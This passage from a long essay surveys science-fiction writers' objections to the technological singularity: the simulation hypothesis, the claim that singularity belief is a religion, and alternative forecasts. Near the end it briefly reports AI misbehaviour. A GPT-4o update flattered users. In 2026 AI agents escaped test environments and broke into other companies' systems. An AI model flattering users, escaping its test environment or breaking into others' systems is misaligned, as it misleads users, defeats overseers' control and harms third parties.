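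He also gives a better answer, which is that evidence for one of the three propositions makes the others less likely, since at least one of them is true. Discovering a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would give us less reason to think we live in a simulation, while running ancestor simulations ourselves would give us much more. So evidence can shift the probability, though Stross is right that nobody inside a simulation could rule the hypothesis out, because the simulators could fake any result.

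A claim may be true even if nobody can test it. For example, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, but no one will ever find out which.

### Is there enough energy?

An astrophysicist at the University of Bologna thinks that physics can rule out at least some versions. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from two known limits. Only so much information can fit inside a given surface, and erasing a bit of it takes a minimum amount of energy. He applied them to three simulations:

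- **The visible universe in full detail.** Storing the data would take more energy than the universe contains.
- **The Earth in full detail.** Merely starting the simulation would mean turning all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and each further step would cost about as much again.
- **The Earth in the coarsest detail that fits our experiments.** Vazza set the level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that the IceCube detector at the South Pole has recorded, since neutrinos can pass through the whole planet. Storing the data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But even a black hole used as a computer would need a geologically long time to simulate one second.

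Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible". His simulators only have to stop people noticing anything odd, so they can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks. In the FAQ, he says Vazza's critique misses the point. Edge and Brown (2026) gave the same reply in a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Their piece for Simulism, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, compares the simulation to a video game, which draws a wall without calculating its molecules.

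Vazza anticipated this, arguing that many people can share a consistent world only if the program keeps a consistent model of it, and that the model takes a great deal of computation once they do physics experiments. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. His own neutrino example suggests that they are right. The program wouldn't need to follow a neutrino through the planet, because it could write a plausible reading into the detector. Vazza concedes in a footnote that a simulator could keep astrophysicists busy with fake data using modest extra computation, and it isn't clear why neutrinos should be much harder to fake than galaxies. Slowness wouldn't be an obstacle either, because we wouldn't notice if each of our seconds took a million years to compute.

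In a Mastodon post that April, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and said he had tested the versions that physics can test. He could find no way to test a simulation of a single mind, or one run in a universe with entirely different physics. That describes his paper fairly, but he didn't test the version Bostrom proposed.

Computers are the main exception to Bostrom's shortcuts, because people can check what they do. If mathematicians in a simulated world run a proof through a checker, the simulation has to check the proof. Bostrom thought the simulation might have to represent every computer down to its individual logic elements. In 2003 this would have taken negligible computing power, but he noted that it could eventually take more than simulating all our brains.

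A simulated civilisation that became posthuman might need too much computing to keep running, especially if it ran simulations of its own. Bostrom concluded that, if so, we should expect the simulators to end our simulation when we are about to become posthuman. He adds in the FAQ that they could instead limit how much computing we use. Stross could have used this as another argument against the singularity, since the simulators might stop one before it got far. That argument would depend on a guess about how much computing the simulators have available.

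### Does logic forbid it?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible". They start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that every consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They treat the fundamental theory of physics as such a set, and conclude that no algorithm captures every physical truth. They propose that nature also contains a non-algorithmic layer that settles the remaining truths. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave this layer out.

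Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about them. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each square on a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. No program can work out, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but an ordinary laptop can calculate each step from the one before. Gödel's theorem would prevent a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an unsolvable problem, and nobody has found a case where it does.

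Faizal and colleagues cite real results about unsolvable problems in physics. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But this theorem applies to idealised systems of infinite size, and a simulator would only have to handle finite ones. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) adds that a statement unprovable in one theory can be provable in another, so Gödel's theorem doesn't stop physicists from reducing a particular physical theory to axioms.

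Other mathematical work points the opposite way. David Wolpert has formally defined what it means for one universe to simulate another, as described in Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), his framework even allows closed loops of universes that simulate one another. That such loops are mathematically possible is no reason to think that any exist.

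### Rucker's blade of grass

In *Accelerando*, Stross describes "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Rudy Rucker, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, objected to people who would happily grind up the Earth to make computronium and then move humanity into a virtual copy of it. He compared this to filling in wetlands to build a cinema that shows nature films (Rucker, 2008). He later reposted the essay as *Realtiy is NOT a Simulation* (his spelling).

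He argues that nature's processes have no shortcuts, so fully simulating a group of particles takes about as many particles and about as much time. A computer smaller than the world therefore has to simplify, for instance by repeating the same wood grain. A computer made from the whole Earth would have enough matter, but grinding up the planet would destroy the patterns that made it worth simulating. The machines could copy every blade of grass first, but he sees no point in replacing the grass, because it already does everything a perfect simulation of it would do.

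This is a persuasive case against trading the Earth for a copy. It is much weaker as proof that we aren't in a simulation already, which is how the later title uses it. Bostrom's simulators don't need to make a perfect copy or destroy their own planet. Rucker could tell that a virtual aspen was a poor imitation because he had seen real ones in Wyoming. Somebody who had seen only simulated aspens would have nothing to compare them with. Rucker also didn't present the essay as an attack on the singularity. In his answers to readers, *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 2*, he wrote that he opposed only this one idea of what might follow it.

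### How to live in a simulation

Stross's last complaint was that none of his three ideas helps much in building a good life. Bostrom largely agrees about the simulation. He advises people who may be living in one to brush their teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals. He says the argument has influenced his intellectual work but has only subtly affected his personal life.

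In "How to Live in a Simulation" (2001), which he wrote after seeing a draft of Bostrom's paper, Hanson suggested that if you might be living in a simulation, you should care less about others, live more for today, be more entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy. Simulators might not keep a dull simulation running, and they might take more interest in famous people. Bostrom thinks such considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly offset them.

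Caring less about others fits poorly with the argument's own assumptions. If simulated people are conscious, they can suffer, and it is as wrong to hurt them as anyone else. The advice would make more sense if you were the only conscious person in your simulation and everybody else were an empty imitation. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would be alone in this way only if one-person simulations were about 100 billion times as common as full ones. They could be that common, because a simulation with one conscious mind instead of 100 billion might also need far less computing, depending on how much a convincing imitation of a person takes.

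The rest of Hanson's advice depends on what simulators like. Some might reward drama and others might reward kindness or a quiet life. With no evidence about which kind we have, these possibilities roughly cancel out, and people have the same reasons for living as they do that they had before.

In 2020 the philosopher Preston Greene warned physicists against experiments that could reveal whether we live in a simulation. If simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop, a simulation loses its value once its inhabitants find out they are simulated, and the simulators might shut it down. Bostrom agrees that it would be wiser not to run such an experiment, but he doubts that anyone could design one, so physicists have no reason to change their plans for now.

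## Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Sterling and Stross also thought that belief in the singularity looked like a religion, and other critics have repeated the charge as AI companies have grown richer. The charge is about why people hold the belief, so progress in chips or brain maps can't settle it. Whether a belief is religious also doesn't determine whether it is true.

### Sterling's five groups

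In his 2004 talk, Sterling sorted people's reactions to the singularity into five groups:

1. Most people didn't know about it and didn't care.
2. Transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits, welcomed it.
3. Passive singularitarians were waiting for the "Rapture of the Nerds", a phrase that Doctorow and Stross later used as the title of a novel.
4. Terrified people expected an apocalypse.
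5. Resisters, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, wanted society to give up selected technologies.

Sterling leaned towards the resisters. He thought singularitarians were waiting as passively as believers in the Rapture, the moment when, many American evangelicals teach, Christ will lift the faithful into heaven. They saw no need to raise funds or motivate voters, because they expected to become superhuman anyway on the strength of "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". He thought the terrified group was shrinking because its members were too fashionable to fear one apocalypse for long.

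Neither description fits 2026. Companies trying to build superhuman AI have raised record sums, and some of the people building it are now terrified too.

### A Christian heresy

In his 2017 talk in Leipzig, Stross called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He is a vehement atheist and said most transhumanists are too, but he thought they couldn't escape the history of the civilisation that produced them. He told his audience that if they treated the singularity as a story and looked for the places where it needs the words "and then a miracle happens", they would find that its believers had reinvented Christianity.

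He and other critics have drawn these parallels:

| Christianity | The singularity |
|---|---|
| The last days | A coming break, after which ordinary history stops |
| The elect | Early adopters, who expect to become superhuman |
| Resurrection and heaven | Uploaded minds that live on in a computer |
| God | A superintelligence |
| Hell | Roko's Basilisk |

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Anyone who had never heard of the idea would be safe, so Stross joked that he had just doomed part of his audience to "an eternity in AI hell". He compared the idea to some of the nastiest ideas in Presbyterian Protestantism. The parallel is striking, but it is poor evidence of what singularitarians believe, since Yudkowsky, who founded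 LessWrong, deleted the post and rejects the argument.

Uploading is a better match for resurrection, because both promise that a particular person will live again. How much superintelligence resembles God depends on who is describing it. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the industry's goal as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Under Good's definition and OpenAI's charter, a machine only has to do better work than people, which it could do without knowing everything or deserving worship.

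### TESCREAL

Stross now applies the charge more widely. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Brennan explains the terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Extropians want to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman mind, and modern cosmism means nearly the same. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better. Effective altruists use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can. Longtermists believe the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

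In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop*, a December 2023 essay in Scientific American, Stross called TESCREAL "essentially a theological program", meant to make its high priests rich. In AFP's 2025 article *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, he said it is what happens when bright former Christians interested in technology "reinvent religion". He regards Christianity as a template for religions that combine ideas from many sources, and he thinks TESCREAL does the same with ideas about technology.

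Brennan thinks the label is useful for showing outsiders what opposing camps in Silicon Valley have in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that nothing about human minds is unique. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists who worry about AI don't want to become posthuman.

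Brennan also answers the charge that belief in the singularity is a religion, arguing that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The manifesto is an awkward example because its signers called their humanism religious, which shows how loosely people use the word. The charge is false if a religion needs a supernatural being, but true if any community with a shared hope counts as one, in which case many political parties are religions too. It counts against singularitarians only if it means that they believe more than their evidence supports.

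### Descent or likeness?

Stross claims that the resemblance to religion is partly inherited. In 2011, a week after publishing his three arguments, he wrote about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker and librarian. According to the extract in Boing Boing (2011), Fyodorov wanted humanity to unite against death, make everyone immortal and resurrect the dead. This would overcrowd the Earth, so people would also have to colonise the oceans and space. His followers became known as the Russian cosmists.

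In Leipzig, Stross traced Fyodorov's influence through his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation. In his *Scientific American* essay, he followed it into science fiction, where he finds cosmist themes everywhere, and on to the billionaires who read the genre when they were young.

Parts of this are well supported. Tsiolkovsky did help found the study of spaceflight, and Elon Musk did name his rocket-landing barges after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels. The supposed link between them is weak, because science fiction writers could have got the ideas of immortality and space colonies from Christianity, from scientists, or from their own wish not to die. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, was more cautious than Stross about Fyodorov's influence. It found a similar contempt for nature in Joris-Karl Huysmans's 1884 French novel *À rebours*,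 and doubted that the novel had influenced any leading transhumanist either. If such similarities turn up easily where nobody suspects influence, a similarity to Fyodorov is weak evidence of his influence.

Gebru and Torres instead trace the values behind the drive to build general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Religion News Service (2026) notes that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also an outspoken eugenicist. Huxley is also a link to Christianity, since he wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, in which the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin describes evolution as heading towards a final union with God.

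The most recent influence is the easiest to trace, and Stross is part of it. He based *Accelerando* on ideas from the extropians' mailing list. *There and Back Again*, an academic article on transhumanism in science fiction, argues that this novel and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* encourage readers to believe in the singularity and in immortality through uploading. This argument supports Stross's view that science fiction spreads such beliefs.

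### What the charge can prove

Stross asked his readers whether transhumanism's ancestry should affect how they judge its validity, and left them to decide. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on LessWrong, most people who replied thought it should not. One pointed out that geometers don't have to be vegetarians just because Pythagoras was one. Another argued that Fyodorov matters only if today's transhumanists share beliefs of his that we already know to be wrong.

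An idea's origin can't show it to be false. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, compares believers in transformative AI to the alchemists who took money from the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II and promised wealth and eternal life. The alchemists failed, and they had bad reasons for believing in the very old dream of making gold. But making gold was possible, and in 1941 physicists made it from mercury by bombarding the mercury with neutrons.

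The origin of a belief can, however, show that its popularity is poor evidence for it. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then learn that a group of clever people believe it. If such people would believe it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the chance rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. But if they would believe it 80% of the time either way, because they want the eternal life it promises, the chance stays at 10%, and you have to look at their reasons. The charge that belief in the singularity is a religion can therefore rebut an appeal to how many clever people hold it, but not a measurement or a proof.

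The philosophers Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord went further and called belief in the singularity fideism, the view that faith doesn't need reason. A reader on LessWrong replied that most singularitarians think they need evidence and think they have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". This is a good answer to the charge of fideism, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because people who badly want something to be true can sincerely overrate the evidence for it.

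Wishful thinking might also explain why believers set overconfident dates or revise them. The American preacher William Miller calculated that Christ would return by 1844, and when nothing happened, some of his followers reinterpreted the prophecy rather than give it up. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed too, and later believers chose later dates. But Vinge gave a range that ends in 2030, so his prediction can be tested within four years. Musk recently predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, reads this as a preacher's vision of the end times and sees no particular reason to expect it. Kahn may be right about Musk's motives, but the forecast can still be checked in 2036.

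### Can a sceptic be too sure?

Critics have motives too. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Stross's 2011 essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument", and hoped Stross would overcome his "personal revulsion" at being associated with singularity fans. Stross's own comments lend some support to the charge of revulsion. He told readers that he was "deathly tired" of fans who demanded to know exactly how soon they could upload themselves, and that he wasn't convinced the singularity wouldn't happen. But Hanson's remark has the same weakness as Stross's remarks about Fyodorov, because Stross could be sick of singularitarians and still be right about the singularity.

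The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out how confident anybody could reasonably be. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's forecast into three events. *A* is the building of human-level AI within a hundred years, *B* is those machines rapidly making themselves far more intelligent, and *C* is the resulting transformation of the world. Since *C* requires *B* and *B* requires *A*:

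P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *B*)

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two factors anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the last from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the three gives a range of 0.2% to about 73%. With more moderate estimates, he got roughly 1% to 50%.

He excluded extreme values because nobody understood minds well enough to justify them. Giving human-level AI only a 1% chance would require a deep insight into how human thought works and why computers can't match it, while giving it 99% would require knowing that no unforeseen obstacle lay ahead. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

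One commenter objected that the lower limit depends on how many steps you count. If you split the last step in two and allow each half the same range of 0.2 to 0.9, the lower limit falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the equation is still exact, which is true but doesn't justify his range. Another commenter worried that the method would give respectable odds to any fantasy we can't disprove, such as Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit. Nielsen answered that we have good evidence about the teapot, because we know where spacecraft have gone and how carefully engineers weigh them.

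The objections weaken Nielsen's figures for the singularity as a whole much more than his point about human-level AI, which is only one step toward it. None of the science fiction writers gave a probability, but Sterling's "It's just not happening" and Stross's flat denial of any takeoff sound like probabilities close to zero. Neither man had the kind of insight Nielsen asks for. Stross took a more reasonable position in his replies to commenters than in the essay.

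### Believers who are afraid

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports his warning that the people building AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He said executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private.

Two of his former colleagues supported him, according to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works there on how people can supervise AI, said that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed, and that competition keeps them building it.

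Wishful thinking doesn't explain this well, since few people want to be killed. Some of Coxon's critics called his warning a publicity stunt, but he gave up his job at the company the publicity would have helped. Researchers who expect superhuman AI soon can also point to results, such as the mathematical proofs and the fast-rising share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided. These results support the forecast that AI will become much more capable, but Hubinger's 10% doesn't follow from them. That figure is his personal judgement, and one critic Gilman cites says Hubinger made it up.

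Fear is still compatible with religion, as Sterling's fourth group shows. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and a Christian, told Gilman that the comparison with the Rapture has some merit. The usual prediction is that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all. "There's like nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me," he said. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects the world to get a little better, unevenly, with new problems at every step.

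People who fear AI make less stark forecasts than Kelly suggests. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at just over 10% leaves almost 90% for other outcomes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Neither estimate implies that the future will be heaven if disaster is avoided.

Kelly also argued that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. He said that language was one, and that no caveman announced it was about to reorganise society. From any point on an exponential curve, he argued, the steep part seems to lie just ahead, so the AI singularity will always be about to happen. His description of the curve is right. If something doubles every year, its level in the tenth year is greater than all earlier years' levels combined, and the same is true in the thirtieth.

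But growth that approaches infinity at a time *T* differs from exponential growth. If capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present, the doubling time is always half the time remaining. It is two years when *T* is four years away, and six months when *T* is one year away. Researchers with a good measure of capability can therefore distinguish this growth from steady exponential growth while it is happening. Kelly's argument works better against a soft takeoff, which Vinge also thought people might fail to notice.

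Gilman takes the charge of religion further than Kelly did. He borrows from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring the last judgement into worldly time. Gilman sees the same pattern in AI, where a small caste believes it is in charge of a technical process that will soon deliver either abundance or extinction. He adds that this belief flatters chief executives by casting them as prophets. Chiang instead argues that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism.

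Gilman's pattern also fits people who were right. In 1939 a few physicists believed that a technical process only they understood could soon destroy cities, and that they had to develop it before Germany did. Six years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Sterling had used the same example in 2004, when he listed the bomb, LSD and computer viruses as three events in history that resembled a singularity. He said the bomb was sudden and seemed to open a new era, but turned out not to be good for us and then became just one of our many tools and problems.

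## What did the writers expect instead, and has it happened?

Instead of a singularity, Sterling expected people to acquire more technology than they could use, and Stross expected attentive machines that never took charge. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, but in 2007 he described how the world would look if it didn't happen.

### A glut of technical riches

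Sterling took his forecast from Vinge, who had written that without superhuman intelligence people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling told his 2004 audience that this sounded like a great description of the present. In his 2013 answer for Edge, he said people were getting this glut instead of a singularity, with "all kinds of mayhem in that junkyard" but no AI Rapture.

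In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best current case for slow absorption. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from eleven years to seven, making the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast.

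Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the seven years as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. Sterling's "never" rules out institutions catching up in this way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their largest productivity gains only in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

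People have taken up AI much faster than that. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported that it had 800 million weekly users. The effects on work were harder to find, at least at first. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and compared their answers with official records. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, and their pay and hours hardly changed. Those workers had chatbots rather than agents, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI can do for them now.

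Mathematics and software have changed much faster. Almost all of the work happens on computers, and proof checkers and tests can reject many bad results without a committee or a clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

Mathematics also has the clearest glut, because AI now produces proofs faster than people can understand them. But other AI agents can build on those proofs anyway. Vinge and Sterling both assumed that people would have to absorb the results. If machines can absorb one another's results, a glut no longer slows them down.

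A glut is also likely early in a soft takeoff, when machines gain abilities faster than people find uses for them. The glut of 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a singularity. The evidence would be better if AI's abilities levelled off while institutions caught up, but so far those abilities have kept rising.

### Ordinary life after a singularity

Sterling thought people living after a singularity wouldn't feel they were "post" anything and would find most of their lives banal. He expected several singularities on different schedules, all of them messy, and thought people would still die.

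His guess that different technologies would advance on different schedules was a good one. In 2004 he pointed out that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks hadn't, and that the world was short of water. Mathematicians now have AI agents that can do a century of work in four days, but plumbers work at much the same speed as they did in 2004.

His remark about banality is hard to reconcile with his other evidence, that the world was still intelligible. If life feels ordinary after a singularity, then ordinary life can't show that none has happened. He could answer that ordinary things need not be intelligible, since most people find their phones ordinary without knowing how they work. But in that case, the world may have been less intelligible in 2004 than he supposed.

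In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, an interview by Liu, Palmer and Erkers, the historian and science fiction writer Ada Palmer says that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are all stages of one computer revolution rather than separate revolutions. She compares this to printing, which kept having new effects for decades, through pamphlets and eventually newspapers. Raven, in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, quotes her with approval and adds that AI's results are "considerably less revolutionary than they're being sold as". Palmer's comparison is a good reason to expect the effects of AI to take decades. It is less helpful for judging whether AI could improve itself, because printing presses could not design better presses.

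Sterling's own historical precedents have the same limitation, since none of them could do research. Besides the atomic bomb, he chose computer viruses for their exponential spread and LSD for the feeling it gave people that the world had changed. He said LSD was "pretty much gone", though it has since returned as an experimental treatment for anxiety. These precedents are better evidence of how people react to an apparent singularity than of whether a real one would stop.

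### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge suggested that the singularity might fail to happen because people never worked out how to write the software. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined ageing nerds wandering around old people's homes by 2040, asking where the singularity was. In this scenario, programmers would attempt ever larger projects to exploit faster hardware, and the projects would fail too badly for any amount of money to hide it. Customers would then stop wanting better chips, so manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed progress. Research that depended on new computers would stagnate too.

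| Vinge's signs of failure | The situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating software remains a job for software engineers | Hobbyists direct agents that write programs for them |
| Projects that exploit more hardware fail more spectacularly | Larger training runs have produced better models |
| Demand for advanced chips falls | AI companies compete to buy them |
| Huge databases exist, but no software can properly exploit them | Language models have learned from much of the web |

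Almost none of what the writers expected has happened. Vinge expected large automation projects to collapse through incompetence, but the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 caused trouble partly because they were good at getting past obstacles.

Stross expected hardware to stall for a different reason. In a comment under his 2011 essay, which CodeProject reproduces, he wrote that chipmakers were already close to the physical limits, with features only 20 nanometres across. He thought they could stack more layers, but that heat would become a serious problem and costs would stop falling. He was partly right. Manufacturers now sell chips labelled 2 nanometres, but that number is no longer the size of any actual part, and each new generation costs far more to develop. AI companies got much of their extra computing power by buying many more chips.

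Vinge also sketched three longer futures without a singularity, plotting humanity's technology against its population instead of against time:

- **A return to MADness.** Countries resume the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, known as mutually assured destruction, and one bad afternoon could ruin civilisation.
- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully, living standards become high everywhere, and people live long enough to care about the distant future.
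- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters destroy much of civilisation, which recovers and falls again.

He thought the last was much more plausible than the second, and wanted self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. These futures cover thousands of years, so two decades is too short a time to tell which is right. None is strictly an alternative to the singularity, because a nuclear war could merely delay it.

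### The serving hand

Stross forecast in 2011 that "increasingly solicitous machines" would surround us, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Chatbots, which can infer what a user wants from an indirect request, fit the first half of that forecast well.

An AI model trained to please people can even serve them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

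It's also less clear now who is serving whom. Doctorow's reverse centaur, which Salon (2026) pictures as a beast with a horse's head and a human behind, is a person who serves a machine. A milder version of this can happen to people who are nominally in charge. In the January 2026 conversation published as Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2026*, hobbyist programmer Brian Slesinsky described how tempting it was to keep his coding agents busy, so that "you end up working at their pace, not yours".

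In his 2017 talk, Stross predicted "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension" but are no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. This describes large language models well, since their developers don't fully understand how they work. But a machine can outperform a human mind without resembling one, just as a 737 flies more than ten times as fast as a seagull.

In the rest of his 2011 forecast, Stross flatly denied that there would be any takeoff, hard or soft. There has been no hard takeoff. A soft takeoff could last decades, so nobody can yet say that one isn't under way. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks between March and October 2026. Two measurements can't establish an exponential trend, but they are hard to reconcile with Stross's confidence.

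### Corporations as slow AIs

In the same 2017 talk, Stross replaced the singularity with another explanation of where the world was going. He said people had already invented artificial intelligence, some time between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations".

A corporation is artificial, but the law treats it as a person. It has goals, and it can replace its employees much as a body replaces cells. Whatever its official purpose, it must bring in money to avoid bankruptcy or a takeover. Brewers and insurers therefore both pursue revenue, just as Omohundro's chess robot would seek computing power. Some companies also find it easier to change the rules than to make a better product. Stross's main example was the car industry, which together with oil and road-building kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

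Chiang had published a similar argument, which Stross came across halfway through writing his talk. Doctorow, who shares the view, summarised it in Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017). He wrote that technology billionaires who fear runaway machines are projecting onto computers what they fear in the businesses they nominally run. Naam had also treated companies as superhuman minds, but he used Intel to show that such minds need not run away, while Stross argued that they can do great harm even if they don't.

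The comparison explains the behaviour of AI companies rather well, and that weakens Stross's case against the singularity. He told the same audience that nobody wanted human-like AI "except some freaks in university cognitive science departments". But if companies have goals of their own, what people want matters less. OpenAI, for example, pursues recursive self-improvement to keep up with its rivals, even though its chief scientist worries about the pace. A company, the slow AI in Stross's comparison, may therefore build a fast one even if most of its customers and many of its staff would prefer it not to.

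A company still has to act through people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Stross noted that companies had relied entirely on human workers for their first century and a half but were now automating rapidly. A company that used AI agents for most of its work would have fewer employees to object and would no longer be slow.

Stross ended with four warnings about deep learning:

- **Propaganda.** He expected campaigns to use people's social media data to find and target those who were easiest to persuade. In a large British experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots could change political opinions, but that tailoring arguments to the individual added little.
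- **Fake video.** He thought that by 2027 nobody would be able to believe a video without a cryptographic signature from the camera. By 2025 OpenAI and Google both offered tools that made realistic video with sound from a written description, and some cameras could sign their pictures. But most people still watch unsigned video and believe much of it.
- **Addictive apps.** He imagined a phone that read its owner's face and generated whatever held their attention. Feeds that learn from clicks and viewing time are common, though they don't need to watch anyone's face.
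- **Mob violence.** He imagined a location-based game that trained its players and then rewarded them for attacking people. No such game has become a significant danger. One reader objected at the time that its developers would have to want the violence, whereas Stross thought the pursuit of profit might be enough.

### How to stop a runaway technology

Suppose people did want to slow an approaching singularity. Sterling offered three methods in 2004, none of them entirely serious.

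The first was for scientists to honour responsible restraint rather than the most dangerous new work, and he suggested a "Relinquishment Nobel". In 2024 the Nobel committees instead rewarded advances in AI. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he shared the physics prize for his work on neural networks. Two DeepMind researchers shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold.

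The idea of restraining AI now attracts attention. In September 2026, the week Coxon's resignation set off public warnings from AI researchers, Butterick noted in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that opinion pieces in major American newspapers were calling for action of any kind. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies, complained that scenarios borrowed from science fiction convey fear but include no realistic policies.

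Sterling's second method was to let business ruin the prestige of science by turning scientists into mercenaries, "put-upon Dilberts and top-secret mandarins". He admitted this would still be dangerous. AI research has since become thoroughly commercial, a change reflected in the subtitle of Finn's *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer". But the money has sped the research up.

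The third method was repression after a catastrophe. Sterling thought that if a singularity technology levelled a few cities, the world might quickly accept a global government that spied on everyone and locked up suspect technologists. He joked that singularity enthusiasts would be easy to round up because they were as loosely organised as virus writers. Some enthusiasts now run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make rounding them up harder.

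American politicians have reacted to much smaller disasters. Finn attributes the current urgency to reports that models escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is much closer to Bill Joy's idea of giving up selected technologies, which Sterling sympathised with, than to the police state Sterling imagined.

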